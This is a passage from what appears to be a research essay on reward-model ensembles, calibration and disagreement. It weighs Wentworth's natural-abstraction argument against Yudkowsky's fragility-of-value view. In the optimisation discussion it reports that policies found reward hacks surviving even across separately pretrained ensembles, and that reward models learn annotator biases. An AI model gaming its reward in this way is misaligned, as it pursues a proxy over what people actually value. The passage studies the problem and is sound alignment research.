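Better calibration also doesn't prove that the ensemble's members represent different groups of people. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every pair. One reward model, with a weight of 0.6, always picks the majority's choice, and another, with a weight of 0.4, picks at random. The ensemble then gives the majority's choice a share of 1.0 on half the pairs and 0.6 on the other half, on average, so its expected squared error is 0.05. This beats the single-model limit of 0.09, even though the second model has learnt nothing.

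The reward models in each ensemble ranked new responses quite differently, with low values of Kendall's tau between their rankings. Because the method trains each new member to correct the ones before it, this disagreement isn't evidence about independently trained models. Random variation could also lower tau, so we can't tell from the low values whether the members represent distinct points of view.

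Even unlimited votes couldn't identify the real groups, because many different mixtures of people produce the same vote shares on every pair. Two teams could therefore train ensembles that predict the same vote shares but whose reward models don't match one for one. In that case, comparing individual reward models would be misleading, and the sensible test of convergence is whether the ensembles predict the same vote shares.

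Split votes complicate the evidence on shared errors too. Kohli's study deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. When annotators split 55 to 45, nine language models that all chose the minority answer counted as making the same mistake, though nearly half of the annotators had also chosen that answer.

### Natural abstractions and fragile values

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a cautious case that varied learners might converge on human values. His argument depends on natural abstractions, concepts that summarise everything about a thing that matters at a distance. "Tree" is one, because someone far from a tree can predict a lot from knowing that it is a tree and almost nothing more from knowing where each of its molecules is. Such concepts are useful to a learner with limited capacity, and neural networks with different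 architectures and training data do develop simple internal representations of trees.

Wentworth argues that human values, like trees, may have a simple representation even though they are messy products of evolution. He gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict the world will develop a simple internal representation of human values. He has since become more confident that such systems will represent the things people care about in this way than that they will do so for human values themselves.

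Even if a system has a concept of human values, something must make it use that concept. Wentworth imagines a second stage of training on human feedback, much like turning a base model into a reward model. The feedback is a proxy for what people value. If it is informative but noisy, the easiest way to predict it may be to use the model's existing representation of human values. If it is too regular, the model can do better by learning how annotators behave, including their mistakes. Wentworth gives this stage a 10% to 20% chance of working if the first stage does, and the whole path about a 10% chance.

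Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, is much more pessimistic. He argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that human values have many separate parts and that losing one could make the future worthless. His main example is a mind with every human value except the desire for novelty, which might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. Nothing would correct the omission, because human values "do not emerge in all possible minds". The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% like your friend.

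The two views lead to different predictions about how reward models will score responses unlike any in the preference data. If values are a natural abstraction that preference training can find, reward models with different bases and data should score new responses in similar and sensible ways, increasingly so as base models improve. If values are fragile, the models may agree about ordinary responses but have gaps, whether individual or shared, that become important only under strong optimisation.

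The experiments on optimisation fit the second prediction better. Reward models agreed less as reinforcement learning went on, and some reward hacks survived even in ensembles of separately pretrained models. A defender of natural abstractions could reply that these reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, and that more capable base models might have a clearer concept of what people value. The failure might also come from the second stage. If annotators consistently prefer confident answers, a reward model that learns this preference is modelling the annotators instead of using its concept of human values, as Wentworth warns could happen.

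Positive evidence is just as hard to interpret. Sadeghi and Becker found that probes for truthfulness transfer between language models from different companies. Reward models also mostly agree about which responses are harmful. Both results fit the natural-abstraction view, but truth and obvious harm are the easiest cases. Yudkowsky could accept that reward models get most of human values right and still argue that the small remaining errors matter.

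Even complete agreement among reward models would not refute the claim that values are complex. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* defines this as a claim about an AI that somebody builds without letting it learn anything further from people. Reward models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and then from human preferences, so they have had plenty of opportunity to absorb complicated values. For the same reason, their agreement is little evidence of what very different minds would value.

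In *but exactly how complex and fragile* (2019), Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, questions how far the argument from complexity and fragility goes. Yudkowsky's phone number analogy suits his argument because a single wrong digit ruins the call. But a reward model that slightly undervalues novelty might only make the policy slightly duller, especially if a KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. The harm from an omission therefore depends on both what is missing and how hard developers optimise.

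Agreement between reward models also cannot show whether they account for the boredom that comes from repetition across conversations. An ordinary reward model scores one response to one prompt at a time. It can penalise repetition within a conversation it is given, but its input does not include the fact that a million other users have just received the same joke. If the joke scores highest, a policy that maximises the reward will tell it every time. Every reward model of this kind omits the value of variety between conversations, so comparing them could not reveal the omission, even if their seeds, base models and preference data varied widely.
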